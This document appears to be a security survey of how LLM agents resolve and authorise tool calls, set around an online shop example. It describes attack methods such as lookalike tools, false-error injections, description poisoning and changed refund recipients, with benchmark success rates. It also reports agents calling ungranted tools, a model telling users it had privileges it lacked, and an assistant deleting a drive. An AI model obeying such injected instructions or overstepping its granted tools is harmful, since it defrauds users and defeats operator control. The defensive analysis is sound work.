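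Neither attack applies directly to the search tools that Anthropic and OpenAI host, which search only the tools and servers that the developer has supplied. An attacker would first need to get a tool into that collection, which could happen if an approved server added dozens of new tools. An agent that searches an open registry is much more exposed. Jawad and Brunel leave catalogues with vetted publishers out of their tests but note that attackers can hijack trusted accounts. In May 2026, attackers used the release pipeline of TanStack, a JavaScript project, to publish 84 malicious versions of its packages.

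### Calls that match the list but not the request

In a ToolFlood attack, the agent calls only listed tools. Each name is spelled correctly and belongs to one tool, and the arguments can fit the schema. A dispatcher that compares the name with L would not detect a problem if a user asked for a delivery route and the call sent an address to a stranger.

The check on L fails here because the model's query determines what is in L. The faulty check in `cleveractors-core` was similar, since it compared the requested name with a list made from that same name. Prompt injection can exploit this. If a hostile delivery note leads the agent to search for a way to export customer records, and the catalogue contains `export_customers`, the search adds the tool to L and the call passes the check.

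Limiting an agent's search to tools in A, the set of authorised tools, prevents it from listing any tool outside A. This limit does not establish whether the user's request calls for a particular tool. Surapani and colleagues distinguish limits on which tools an agent can see from a check on whether the current step requires the selected tool. For example, the shop may authorise `redirect_parcel` in general, but a customer who asks only where a parcel is has not asked the agent to send it elsewhere.

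### Making every name callable in advance

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and load the whole catalogue into the dispatcher's lookup table at the start. This is the simplest design, because the dispatcher must be able to run any tool that a search might return. The developer expects the model to call a tool only after finding it, but a model that writes the right name can skip the search, as in the notebook that ran `add_msg`.

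The model may not have to guess the name of a tool it hasn't searched for yet. In OpenAI's system, the model can see a deferred function's name and description from the start unless the developer has grouped the function with others, and the search mainly adds the details of its arguments. In Anthropic's system, strict mode doesn't prevent calls to tools the model hasn't found yet, because the API builds strict mode's grammar from the full list of tools. Strict mode is not available for tools that come through Anthropic's MCP connector, according to Anthropic's *Tool reference*.

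The dispatcher therefore needs its own record of which tools the current task has unlocked. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skilder, a commercial product that works this way. The agent first sees a catalogue of roles, such as customer support, and must load a role before it can use that role's tools. The server rejects calls to any other tool. In the company's tests, which used a simulation of this server, no forbidden call ran.

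An agent that must search for a tool before calling it can still load any role in its catalogue, so the search does not serve as authorisation. The protection comes from the limit the operator sets on the catalogue when the session begins. In one test, a user claimed that a manager had approved the deletion of some accounts. The models behaved safely in 58.3% of trials when every tool was listed, and in all trials with Skilder, whose catalogue left out the administrator role. A group of specialised agents also reached 100% once a rule excluded the administrator, which suggests that the restriction mattered more than the search.

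### What each kind of approval costs

An operator can decide what an agent may use before the task, when a search finds a new tool, or at each call:

| Approach | Flexibility | Interruptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed catalogue | The agent cannot use a new tool until the operator updates the catalogue | None during a task | Tasks fail when a necessary tool is missing |
| Approval at discovery | The agent can use a new tool as soon as someone approves it | One for each new or changed tool | The reviewer cannot foresee how the agent will use it |
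| A person approves each call | The agent can use any tool | One for each call | People stop reading the requests |
| Software authorises each call | The agent can use any tool that the rules cover | Few, but calls take longer | The rules can be wrong |

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example of what a fixed list can miss. A user asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a certain file, and the agent discovers only during the task that it must search a cloud drive. The paper also notes that users accept the vast majority of permission requests.

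ToolFence leaves most of these decisions to ordinary code, which checks each call against a set of permissions. An LLM that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions writes those permissions. If a call needs a missing permission, a separate LLM decides whether the task justifies adding it. With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.0 percentage points, and in a subset of runs the agent took 1.63 times as long. These drawbacks are modest, but new permissions still depend on a model's judgement.

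Unlike a check at the call, approval at discovery can happen before the model reads the tool's description. *Jumping the line*, a 2025 article by the security company Trail of Bits, shows that instructions hidden in a description can change how a model uses its other tools, even if it never calls the new one. Refusing a call may come too late to prevent this, so a client has to keep new and changed definitions out of search until they are approved.

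For the shop, a combination would work better than any single approach. The client could hold `redirect_parcel` on Tuesday until the operator has reviewed it, and the agent could meanwhile refer the customer to staff. If the operator approves the tool, the dispatcher should still check at each call that the parcel belongs to the logged-in customer. Tools that only read public information could get a lighter review, leaving the operator more time for those that move parcels or money.

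## Attacks on names compared with attacks on arguments

An argument-level attack alters the values passed to a tool, while a name-level attack changes which tool runs. For example, to stop a thief from redirecting a parcel with an argument-level attack, the shop's dispatcher has to check the parcel number, which is an argument of the call. Checking the tool's name would not help, because the agent is allowed to use `redirect_parcel`. Both kinds of attack can cost the shop the same amount of money, but a check that stops one often misses the other.

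### Four calls by one payment agent

Consider a customer who has returned a £30 order. The shop's `issue_refund` tool takes an order number, an amount and a recipient account, and the shop permits refunds only to the account that paid for the order. A delivery partner's server is also connected to the agent, and it offers a tool called `issue_refund_v1`. The agent might write any of these calls:

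| Call | Tool | Arguments | Result if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, safe arguments | `issue_refund` | The order, £30, the customer's account | The customer gets the refund |
| Right tool, changed recipient | `issue_refund` | The order, £30, a thief's account | The thief gets the refund |
| Lookalike tool, safe arguments | `issue_refund_v1` | The order, £30, the customer's account | The partner gets the customer's bank details, and the refund may never arrive |
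| Unlisted tool | `delete_account` | The customer's ID | The customer loses the account |

Four checks could examine a call before it runs:

- **Exact name matching** compares the name, character by character, with a list of permitted names.
- **Schema validation** tests whether the arguments have the declared names and types.
- **Value authorisation** asks whether this user and task permit these particular values.
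- **Tool identity** compares the function that the name resolves to, and the server it is on, with the ones that the operator approved.

| Call | Exact name matching | Schema validation | Value authorisation | Tool identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, safe arguments | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Right tool, changed recipient | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Lookalike tool, safe arguments | Fails only if the lookalike is not on the list | Passes | Passes | Fails |
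| Unlisted tool | Fails | Passes if the validator uses the function's own schema | Fails only if the check rejects tools that have no rules | Fails |

Schema validation may not stop any of the harmful calls, because a thief's account number has the same format as a customer's. It does catch malformed arguments, which could otherwise cause errors in later checks.

Exact name matching works better when the operator types the list by hand, because a lookalike such as `issue_refund_v1` is not on it. If the client builds the list from whatever tools its servers offer, the lookalike is included and passes the check.

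The identity check stops both the lookalike and the unlisted tool. It enforces the security condition from the first section, that every name must resolve to an authorised tool or an error. Name matching approximates this check with less computation. Neither method detects the changed recipient, so the agent also needs a value check. This must come after the identity check because whether a value is safe depends on which function will receive it. For example, the customer's bank details are safe to send to the shop's payment function but not to the partner's.

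### Lookalike tools and extra parameters in MCP Security Bench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested attacks on both names and arguments. They started with 304 genuine tools and 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding a national park or creating a document. They altered copies of the tools to make 405 attack tools, and combined these with the tasks into 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. Ten models ran the tools over MCP.

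In the name-collision attack, the attacker adds a copy of a genuine tool with `_v1` at the end of its name, such as `search_pubmed_advanced_v1`. Because the two names differ, this is a lookalike and not a name collision in the sense of the earlier sections. The benchmark scores this attack only in combination with the false-error attack, in which the lookalike returns a fake error message with an instruction to do something harmful before the model can get its result. The combined attack succeeds if the harmful action takes place, for instance if a phone number in a file has changed.

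In the out-of-scope-parameter attack, the tool's schema includes a parameter for the name of the calling model, which the tool doesn't need. The attack succeeds if the model supplies this argument.

Zhang and colleagues report these success rates:

| Model | Lookalike tool with false error | False error alone | Out-of-scope parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.00% | 19.02% | 46.25% |
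| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.50% | 17.05% | 58.75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.25% | 27.21% | 98.75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.00% | 66.55% | 82.50% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.25% | 25.86% | 62.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.50% | 19.02% | 36.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.75% | 85.25% | 92.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.00% | 65.90% | 93.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.00% | 64.92% | 95.00% |
| GPT-5 | 0.00% | 1.31% | 98.75% |
| Average | 14.62% | 39.21% | 76.50% |

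The measured success rate was five times as high for attacks on arguments as for attacks on names, but the two rates are not comparable. The lookalike attack works only if the model chooses the wrong tool and then obeys the error message, while the parameter attack requires only one mistake. The models could also avoid the lookalike by choosing the genuine tool, whereas the parameter tests offered no genuine alternative to the altered tool.

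The outcomes differ in severity too. A successful lookalike attack might alter a file or stop a program, but the parameter attack discloses only the model's name. The schema openly declares the parameter, so a model that fills it in is following the tool's definition. Unlike in the refund to a thief, nobody has altered a value. The high rates do show that models rarely reject a parameter that a tool defines, which would matter more if the parameter were a password.

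GPT-5 rarely took the second step, obeying a false error in only 1.31% of cases even when it had no other tool to choose. Its 0% in the lookalike test is therefore almost no evidence of whether it would pick a lookalike. It called the genuine tool in 90% of that test's runs, but it may have tried the lookalike first.

Another attack in the benchmark, preference manipulation, advertises the attacker's tool as the best in the world. Against GPT-5, this attack succeeded in 1.25% of cases when the second step was a false error and in 86.25% when the second step was the extra parameter. The order was reversed for GPT-4o-mini, at 50% and 5%, so dividing one rate by another doesn't show how often a model chose the attacker's tool.

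A fair comparison would give the model a genuine tool and a lookalike, and record which one it calls first. MSB doesn't report this. Its samples for these attacks are also fairly small. The rates in the lookalike and parameter columns are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 instances for each model. A model with no successful attacks in 80 instances could still have a true rate of up to about 4.5%.

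### Results on newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun MSB on models from 2026. The closest substitute for the lookalike test is a study of WebMCP, a protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, assumed that the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. An attack succeeded if the agent called the attacker's tool and the tool sent task data to the attacker:

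| What the attacker's script did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered its tool under the genuine tool's name before the genuine one loaded | 100% | 100% |
| Added a tool whose description presented it as a required step | 78% | 38% |
| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% |

A model's judgement can't help in the first row, because the model sees only one tool with that name. In the second row, the model chooses the tool, and the description misled GPT-5.4 in most runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than a third. Marking the attacker's tool as read-only, with no other change, produced success rates of 60% and 100%. In these tests the model had to make only one mistake, as in MSB's parameter attack. The results suggest that an attacker can steer newer models to the wrong tool more often than the 14.62% reported in MSB, but these attacks relied on the tool's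 description or label rather than a similar name.

Users are likely to notice when an attacker's tool takes over a genuine tool's name, because the agent usually fails to complete its task. Agents completed 17% of the tasks under this attack, but 81% when the attacker's tool merely claimed in its description to be a necessary step.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* summarises a test of 27 models in which an injected instruction presents an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted it in 98% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. These figures combine several kinds of unauthorised action, so they do not give a separate rate for attacks on arguments. But they suggest that a business that switches to a cheaper model may need stronger checks outside the model.

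### Arguments that the schema does not define

A model can also add an argument that nobody asked for. *HALLPERM* (short for "hallucinated permissions"; Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) tested this without an attacker. Each of its six simulated tools had a documented schema, shown to the model, and an actual schema with extra arguments that the server would silently accept. The file tool, for instance, had hidden arguments called `delete` and `sudo`. The prompts for the five risky tools requested something that only a hidden argument could provide. The sixth tool, for weather, was a harmless control.

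The design gives:

16 models × 6 tools × 4 phrasings × 2 system prompts = 768 instances

The benchmark has two measures. The Implicit Privilege Escalation Rate (IPER) concerns the structured call, and the Semantic Risk Rate (SRR) concerns the text that the model writes with it:

IPER = (calls that contain a risky hidden argument) / (all instances)

SRR = (responses whose text claims or implies a privilege that the tool did not grant) / (all instances)

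The researchers calculated the SRR by searching each response for phrases such as "outside the sandbox" and passing any matches to GPT-4o-mini for a final decision.

IPER was 0.78%, or six instances. Three came from Qwen2.5 7B, two from Llama 3.1 8B, one from Qwen2.5 14B and none from the eight proprietary models. SRR was 65.95%. It reached 100% for the tool that runs code and 84.4% for the database tool, although no call to either tool had a hidden argument.

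Alam and colleagues give an example in which the model misleads the user without gaining any privilege. A user asks the agent to run code outside its sandbox, the restricted environment that keeps the code away from the rest of the computer. The model writes a valid call with only the documented `code` argument, but tells the user that the code will run outside the sandbox. A real server would run the code inside the sandbox as usual.

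Their other example is more worrying. A user wants to send a copy of a chat to another address without telling the other participant. The model puts the address in the documented `to` field and a summary of the chat in the documented `body` field, instead of using the hidden argument for blind copies. A schema can't reject this call because the fields and types are correct, and the problem is who receives the summary and why.

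The SRR probably overstates the danger. Every prompt for a risky tool asked for a privilege, and in half of the runs the system prompt told the model to try its best even if the tool lacked the necessary capability. A model that only repeated the request in its explanation could therefore count as unsafe. The classifier may also have counted some refusals as unsafe. The 100% for the code tool includes runs in which the system prompt told the model to inform the user if the tool couldn't do the task, and refusals were among the most common behaviours in the study. The classifier agreed well with the researchers' hand labels on 100 responses, but this doesn't rule out a problem with one tool.

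A stricter system prompt that forbade undocumented arguments reduced IPER from 0.93% to 0.60%. With six such calls in total, that difference is one or two calls. SRR rose slightly, from 64.6% to 67.3%. The study ran each configuration once. It had no real server, so it measured what the models wrote but not what their calls would have done.

Hidden arguments are easy to deal with. A validator that refuses undeclared arguments would have stopped all six calls. The server's developer can also remove the hidden arguments or require a separate permission for them, but none of these measures would stop the chat summary.

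### The missing check on values

The shop's rule that a refund must go to the account that paid for the order is a check on values. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026) audited the public code of three common toolkits for default checks of this kind. The toolkits were LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none has a default fail-closed check on the values in each call. A fail-closed check refuses the call if a rule is missing or an error occurs.

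A developer can add a check. LangChain, for instance, supports approval by a person, but the developer has to set it up. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the permissions of the key it uses. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount or customer the model wrote. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

The paper's own remedy is ScopeGate, a piece of ordinary code between the model and the tools. It puts each call through these steps:

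1. It looks for the tool's name in the operator's policy, and refuses unlisted or misspelled names.
2. It checks that each restricted argument has a value from an approved set, such as the merchant's own account.
3. For payments, it checks that the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. For actions with side effects that require one, it demands a trusted idempotency key, a marker that lets the system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
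5. It permits the call only if all of these checks succeed, and treats any error as a refusal.

The operator has to write the policy without using any model output. Otherwise, the injected text that changes the recipient could also add that recipient to the approved set.

In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, a fixed call asked to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default dispatcher made the change. ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account was not in the approved set. The other tests were small:

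| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attacks, including altered names, wrong types and extreme amounts | 48 calls | ScopeGate allowed none |
| GLM-5.2 as an attacker that learned the reason for each refusal | 40 attempts, of which 29 were unauthorised calls | ScopeGate allowed none of the 29 |
| Legitimate calls from two models | 10 calls | ScopeGate refused none |
| A payment agent running Latam-GPT, a Latin American adaptation of Llama 3.1 | 10 unauthorised payouts | ScopeGate refused all 10 |

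The prepared attacks exposed a mistake in an earlier version. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling lets NaN through. The corrected rule permits an amount only if it is within the range.

The same researcher wrote the control, the prepared attacks and the policy, so the results are little evidence of how ScopeGate would perform against attacks designed by someone else. The test of legitimate calls is the weakest part. ScopeGate refused none of the ten calls, which is compatible with a true rate of wrongful refusals of up to about 31%. A company that often pays new suppliers would also have to keep extending its approved set.

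ScopeGate also looks up its rules by the tool's name. If a partner's server offers another tool called `issue_refund` and the dispatcher resolves the name to that tool, the call passes every step as long as its values are acceptable. Of the four calls above, ScopeGate would stop the one with the changed recipient, the one to the unlisted tool, and the one to the lookalike if the lookalike's name differs. It needs a separate identity check for tools that share a name.

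### Are names the easier problem?

Attacks on names are arguably easier to block than attacks on arguments. A list of permitted tools is finite, so a program can always check whether a name is on it by exact comparison, without knowing what the user wants. Deciding whether an action is safe in its context is much harder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in LLM agents, argues that doing so in general runs into the halting problem, the proven result that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop. A harmless command may prepare for a harmful one several steps later, so a perfect check would have to predict everything the agent does next.

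This reasoning assumes an agent that can run without limit, but most agents have a maximum number of steps. Predicting all of those steps would still be impractical. However, a developer doesn't need to judge every argument perfectly. Checking that a recipient is in an approved set or that an amount is within a ceiling is as decidable as checking a tool's name. The hard cases are arguments with no such rule, such as the text of an email or a chat summary.

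Models seem to get tool names right most of the time. Akash and Gupta tested five versions of Anthropic's Claude 4 models on conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and found no calls to nonexistent tools among 2,599 calls, so the true rate is probably below 0.115%. Among the open-weight Qwen3 models, the rate rose from 0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.87% at 14 billion, then fell to 0% at 32 billion. These were ordinary benchmark tasks, but Czapla's tests showed that a misleading conversation can get Claude models to call an unlisted tool.

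Restricting which tools an agent can call also stops many attacks. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had an LLM read each user's request and write a plan before the agent read any outside text. The plan names the tools that the task needs, limits some arguments and sometimes fixes an order. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan, first its name and then its arguments.

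Shavit replayed recorded runs from the benchmark AgentDojo, in which hidden instructions had succeeded against an undefended agent in 45.7% of the test runs:

| Defence | Attack success | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | None |
| An LLM selects the tools for each task | 6.5% | No loss |
| Tools and arguments, with no check on reading the user's own data | 4.3% | Blocks 8.8% of tasks |
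| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | Flags a call in 40% of tasks |

The plan's list of tools alone brought attack success close to the 6.5%. Checking arguments and order reduced it by only a few more percentage points and interfered with many legitimate tasks.

This result depends on the attacks in the benchmark. In one of them, a user asks who is attending an event, and an instruction hidden in the event's description tells the agent to send an email. The task doesn't need an email tool, so the list stops the attack. If the user had asked the agent to pay an invoice and the hidden text had changed the recipient, the payment tool would have been on the list, and the list would not have stopped the attack. The lists were also much narrower than an ordinary tool list, because the LLM wrote a new one for each request.

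The recorded agent used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Shavit tried the attacks on a current agent in a small live test, none succeeded, even without a defence. The comparison therefore shows which check would have stopped these attacks on an old model, but not which check matters more for a new one.

Even where a list of names works, somebody has to decide what each name stands for. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, argue that hiding dangerous tools from the model moves the need for trust to the tools' contracts, the declarations of what each tool does, how risky it is and who may use it. A dangerous tool declared harmless in its contract would stay visible. Hiding a tool also protects the user only if the dispatcher blocks calls to it, as the Kubernetes server example showed. Comparing names is easy, but establishing that a name belongs to the right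 tool, and that the tool matches its contract, can be as difficult as judging an argument.

### A shell hides names inside arguments

General-purpose tools blur the distinction between names and arguments. A shell tool runs its text argument as a command, so a call named `shell` might list files or delete them, depending on the command named in the argument. The dispatcher resolves `shell` to a function, and the shell then resolves the command's name to a program. A check on tool names covers only the first lookup.

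The `code` argument in HALLPERM has the same property, because a model that can write a program to delete files can do so without a hidden argument called `delete`. A database tool that accepts any query is similar, as is `install_skill`, whose argument names something to download. Structured decoding can also push a forbidden name into an argument, as in Czapla's example, where a call to `read_secret` ends up in the address passed to `read_url`.

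Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers on the public internet and found 687 tool instances that could run shell commands without access controls. Many of these instances may come from copies of one popular server. The tool names on a server with a shell tool indicate very little about what a caller can do.

Some software applies its rules to a tool call's arguments as well as to the tool's name. The documentation for Docker's agent software shows how to permit `shell:cmd=ls*`, which covers commands that begin with `ls`, the command for listing files, and how to forbid commands that begin with `sudo`, which runs a program with administrator powers. The software applies the rules that forbid calls first, then those that permit them, then those that ask the user.

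Such patterns help prevent accidents, but they are weaker than a list of names. If the software compares only the text, a line can begin with a permitted command and continue with a different one. There is also usually more than one way to write a forbidden action. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted applies here, but a pattern that ends in a wildcard permits an unlimited number of strings, most of which nobody has considered.

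A developer can make tool names meaningful again by replacing the shell with narrower tools. If the shop's agent only needs to read log files, it can use a `read_log` tool that accepts one of five file names, and exact matching can check both the tool name and the argument. The agent loses flexibility, and someone has to write a new tool for each new need.

That is not practical for a coding agent, which may need to run almost any program. Its safety depends more on where the shell runs and with which permissions than on names or patterns. On an isolated machine with a copy of the project, no customer data and no payment credentials, a mistaken command can at worst spoil the copy. The permissions have to cover all of the agent's tools together, because *MCP-38* points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of everything it has loaded. Blocking the shell's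 internet access does little good if `read_url` can send out what the shell has read.

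## Organising the threat model

A threat model lists what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, and which check should stop each kind of harm. The cases in the earlier sections can look similar in a log, where each appears as a tool call that ran. They differ in where the tool name came from and which check was missing, and a threat model can be built from those differences.

### Nine cases side by side

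| Case | Who supplied the name | What resolved it | Absent or misplaced check | Attacker needed? | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add_msg` in the Solveit notebook | The model, unprompted | A lookup in the notebook's namespace | No comparison with the tools the user had granted | No | A new note on the page |
| GPT-5.2's calls to `read_url` | The model, limited to listed names | An ordinary lookup | No check that the call fitted the request | No, though a tester had faked the history | Nine requests to a harmless page |
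| Hidden tools on the Kubernetes server | A tester's direct request | The server's call handler | The filter covered the list but not the calls | No, any caller with the name could do it | A deleted test pod |
| Undeclared tools in `cleveractors-core` | The model | A temporary agent | The check used a list made from the requested name | No | None reported |
| Guessed repository owners and skill identifiers | The model | GitHub or ClawHub | No check on the publisher | Yes, to register the name | A planted program ran in tests |
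| Install commands in `llms.txt` files | A company's documentation | A package registry | No check on the publisher | Yes, to register the name | Companies installed harmless test packages |
| Two A2A agents with one name | The caller, correctly | First match or last registration | No refusal of duplicates | Usually, but duplicates can be accidental | Requests reached the wrong agent in tests |
| Flooded search results | The attacker, through the catalogue | An ordinary lookup | No vetting of the tools that filled the results | Yes | Not measured |
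| Replaced payout account | A fixed test call, correctly | LangChain's default dispatcher | No check on values | Usually, but a model can also write a wrong value | A simulated merchant's account changed |

Checking each name against the list of tools would have stopped three of the nine cases: the calls to `add_msg`, to the hidden Kubernetes tools and to the undeclared tools in `cleveractors-core`. In the other six, the agent used a listed tool and the problem was something else, such as who had published a download or which of two agents answered to a name.

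In several of these cases, a developer relied on a name to prove something it cannot. The notebook's code treated the existence of a function called `add_msg` as the user's permission to run it. A2A hosts treated an agent's name as its identity, and coding assistants accepted a repository's address without checking who owned it.

Four of the nine cases needed no attacker, so a threat model that starts by listing attackers would leave them out. The side effects are mostly trivial because researchers designed the tests that way. The tests show how far each call got, but not how much damage a similar call could do with real payment credentials.

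### Assets and actors

The online shop's assets are its money, its customers' records and accounts, and the parcels in transit. The dispatcher's credentials are an asset too, since they give access to the rest. The log is also an asset, because without it nobody can establish afterwards which tool ran.

The actors are the customers and staff who make requests, the operator who sets the rules, the people who publish tools, servers and skills, and strangers whose text the agent reads. Anyone who can send a message directly to the dispatcher or to an MCP server is also an actor. Any of them can cause harm by mistake, so separating attackers from everyone else is of little use at this stage.

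This list of actors leaves out the language model because the model has no authority of its own. The shop can treat it as a source of text that may be wrong. In their September 2026 survey, Surapani and colleagues instead arrange authority in five layers: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool endpoints. Giving agents their own layers helps when one agent hands part of a task to another, because a reviewer can check that the second agent received no more authority than the first one had. The extra layers make little difference for a shop with a single agent.

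### Six stages and their conditions

A trust boundary is a point where something passes from one party's control into a place where another party relies on it. Between a tool's publication and its side effect there are six such points, and each can have a condition that a developer can test:

| Stage | What crosses the boundary | Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A tool, skill or server enters a catalogue | Only an approved publisher can add or change an entry in the agent's catalogue | The registry, or the operator with a private catalogue |
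| Discovery | A tool's description enters the prompt | Every listed tool is authorised, in the version that the operator approved | The client |
| Model output | Text becomes a tool call | Every call matches a recorded model response, or comes from another source that the operator has approved | The software that runs the agent |
| Name resolution | A string becomes one function, agent or download | Each name leads to exactly one target or an error, whatever the order of registration | The dispatcher |
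| Authorisation | A call meets the operator's rules | The dispatcher refuses the call unless a rule permits this function, with these values, for this user and task | The dispatcher or the server |
| Execution | A function acts on another system | With the dispatcher's checks switched off, the credentials alone still block anything outside A | Whoever issues the credentials |

The security condition from the first section covers name resolution and the first half of authorisation. The other conditions cover the other points where the cases failed. For example, the carrier that added `redirect_parcel` was an approved publisher, so the publication condition held, but the discovery condition failed because the tool reached the prompt before the operator had reviewed it. If the operator had approved the tool, the authorisation condition would still have had to stop a thief from using somebody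 else's order number, because it covers the values in a call as well as the function called.

No condition requires the model to write the right tool name, because nobody can test every conversation. The later conditions have to hold even if the model writes the worst possible name. A developer can still use structured decoding to reduce mistakes, but the threat model should not depend on it.

The execution condition is the hardest to meet. Czapla's GitHub token didn't meet it, because the token permitted more than `list_issues`. Services often don't offer credentials limited to the tools one task needs. In that case, the operator can list the actions that the credentials permit but the agent isn't allowed to take, to show what only the dispatcher blocks.

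### The origin of a call and permission for it

The condition on model output is needed because the authorisation stage can approve a call that no model made, even though it checks every call. In August 2026, the security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel that let a dispatcher accept such calls. AWS has since fixed its flaw. Its advisory, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), states that only tools already configured for the agent could run, so a dispatcher that checked names against that configuration would have let the calls through.

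Wysopal, in *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, an article for the security company Veracode, concludes that a correctly shaped call is not evidence that anyone authorised it. The origin of a call and permission for it are separate facts, and all four combinations occur:

| | The tool is permitted | The tool is not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **A model wrote the call** | An ordinary refund | `add_msg` in the notebook |
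| **No model wrote the call** | CoreBreak | The tests on the Kubernetes server |

A check on origin would not have helped in the notebook, because Claude wrote the call to `add_msg`. But a permission check does not show that the agent made the call, which matters when the operator permitted the tool assuming that other safeguards would run first. For example, a shop might allow refunds because its agent reads the complaint and a filter examines the conversation, so a call that does not come from the agent bypasses both steps.

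The condition also allows calls from approved sources other than a model, because a company's own scripts may legitimately use an MCP server. A server that accepts both kinds of call could record the source of each one and apply separate permissions to each source.

A recorded model response does not fully establish where a call came from, since a hostile delivery note may have led the model to write it. Surapani and colleagues handle this with two graphs. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it may go. When the model makes a call, the first graph determines what authority is available, and the second determines whether the call may use it, given the content behind it. A tool such as `read_order` appears in both graphs because it needs authorisation and returns text that a stranger may have written.

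However, their definition of a tool invocation covers only "model-mediated" requests that affect a system outside the model, and a CoreBreak call was not model-mediated. A team that used this definition to decide which requests to check could miss those that don't come through the model.

### How existing frameworks classify three incidents

An accidental unlisted call, a lookalike tool and a changed argument are useful for comparing frameworks, because each needs a different check.

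*MCP-38*, from March 2026, has 38 numbered entries in five groups. Its method starts with four surfaces, which is close to organising by boundary: the user's interaction with the agent, the client, the protocol and the server. For each surface, the researchers asked what an adversary could control or forge, so a mistake with no adversary has no entry of its own. They then kept only threats that someone had demonstrated, in a laboratory or in real use.

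The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of the ten most serious risks to web applications. OWASP (2025) released a similar list for agentic applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP's list for MCP is still in beta.

| Framework | Accidental unlisted call | Lookalike tool | Changed argument |
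|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-38* | No entry; the nearest are the confused deputy, excessive permissions and overreliance on the model's safeguards | Name spoofing, and possibly cross-server shadowing or preference manipulation | One of at least five entries, depending on where the instruction came from |
| OWASP's agentic list | Probably ASI02, tool misuse; possibly ASI03, privilege abuse | ASI02 for a tool, ASI04 for a server, ASI07 for an agent | ASI01, goal hijack, or ASI02 |
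| OWASP's MCP list | Insufficient authentication and authorisation | Tool poisoning or supply chain attacks | Prompt injection, or command injection if the value is a command |
| Surapani and colleagues | Nobody delegated authority for the tool | The call goes to an endpoint that the delegation did not cover | The value is outside the delegated scope, or came from content with no authority to set it |
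| The six stages | Authorisation, for the function | Publication, discovery or name resolution, depending on how the tool got in | Authorisation, for the values |

The agentic list can cover accidents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as the misuse of legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, and only the last of these requires an attacker. *OWASP ASI02*, a guide to the entry by the security company Adversa AI, opens with a December 2025 case in which a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache and it deleted an entire drive. The agent made a mistake with a tool it was allowed to use, so this isn't quite an unlisted call, but it shows that people already apply the entry to accidents.

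ASI02 is too broad. All three incidents can be classified under it, although one needs a check on the function, another a check on the tool's identity, and the third a check on values. A company that reported 12 incidents under ASI02 would learn very little about which of these checks to build.

Sources also disagree about how to classify lookalike tools. Berenstein (2025), in *OWASP top 10 for agentic applications 2026*, a summary for the testing company Giskard, gives an example under ASI02 (tool misuse) in which an agent calls a malicious tool named `report` instead of `report_finance`. *MCP-38* maps its entry for name spoofing to ASI04 (supply chain). Both classifications are defensible, because publishing a lookalike creates a supply-chain problem and an agent's call to it is a case of tool misuse. But two teams could count the same incident under different headings, or one team could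 count it twice.

*MCP-38* also double-counts some attacks. Text that presents a tool as the preferred choice appears as an example under description poisoning, name spoofing and preference manipulation. Cross-server shadowing has two meanings. In the summary table, a malicious server overrides another server's tool by using a conflicting name. In the full entry, the malicious server leaves the other tool in place and plants an instruction that changes how the model uses it, for instance by adding a hidden recipient to an email. Because the first attack is name-level and the second is argument-level, the entry number alone does not identify which check was missing.

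The lists' labels are also easy to confuse. MCP07 in OWASP's MCP list is insufficient authentication and authorisation, while MCP-07 in *MCP-38* is command injection. If an incident report gives only the number, a reader could apply the wrong fix.

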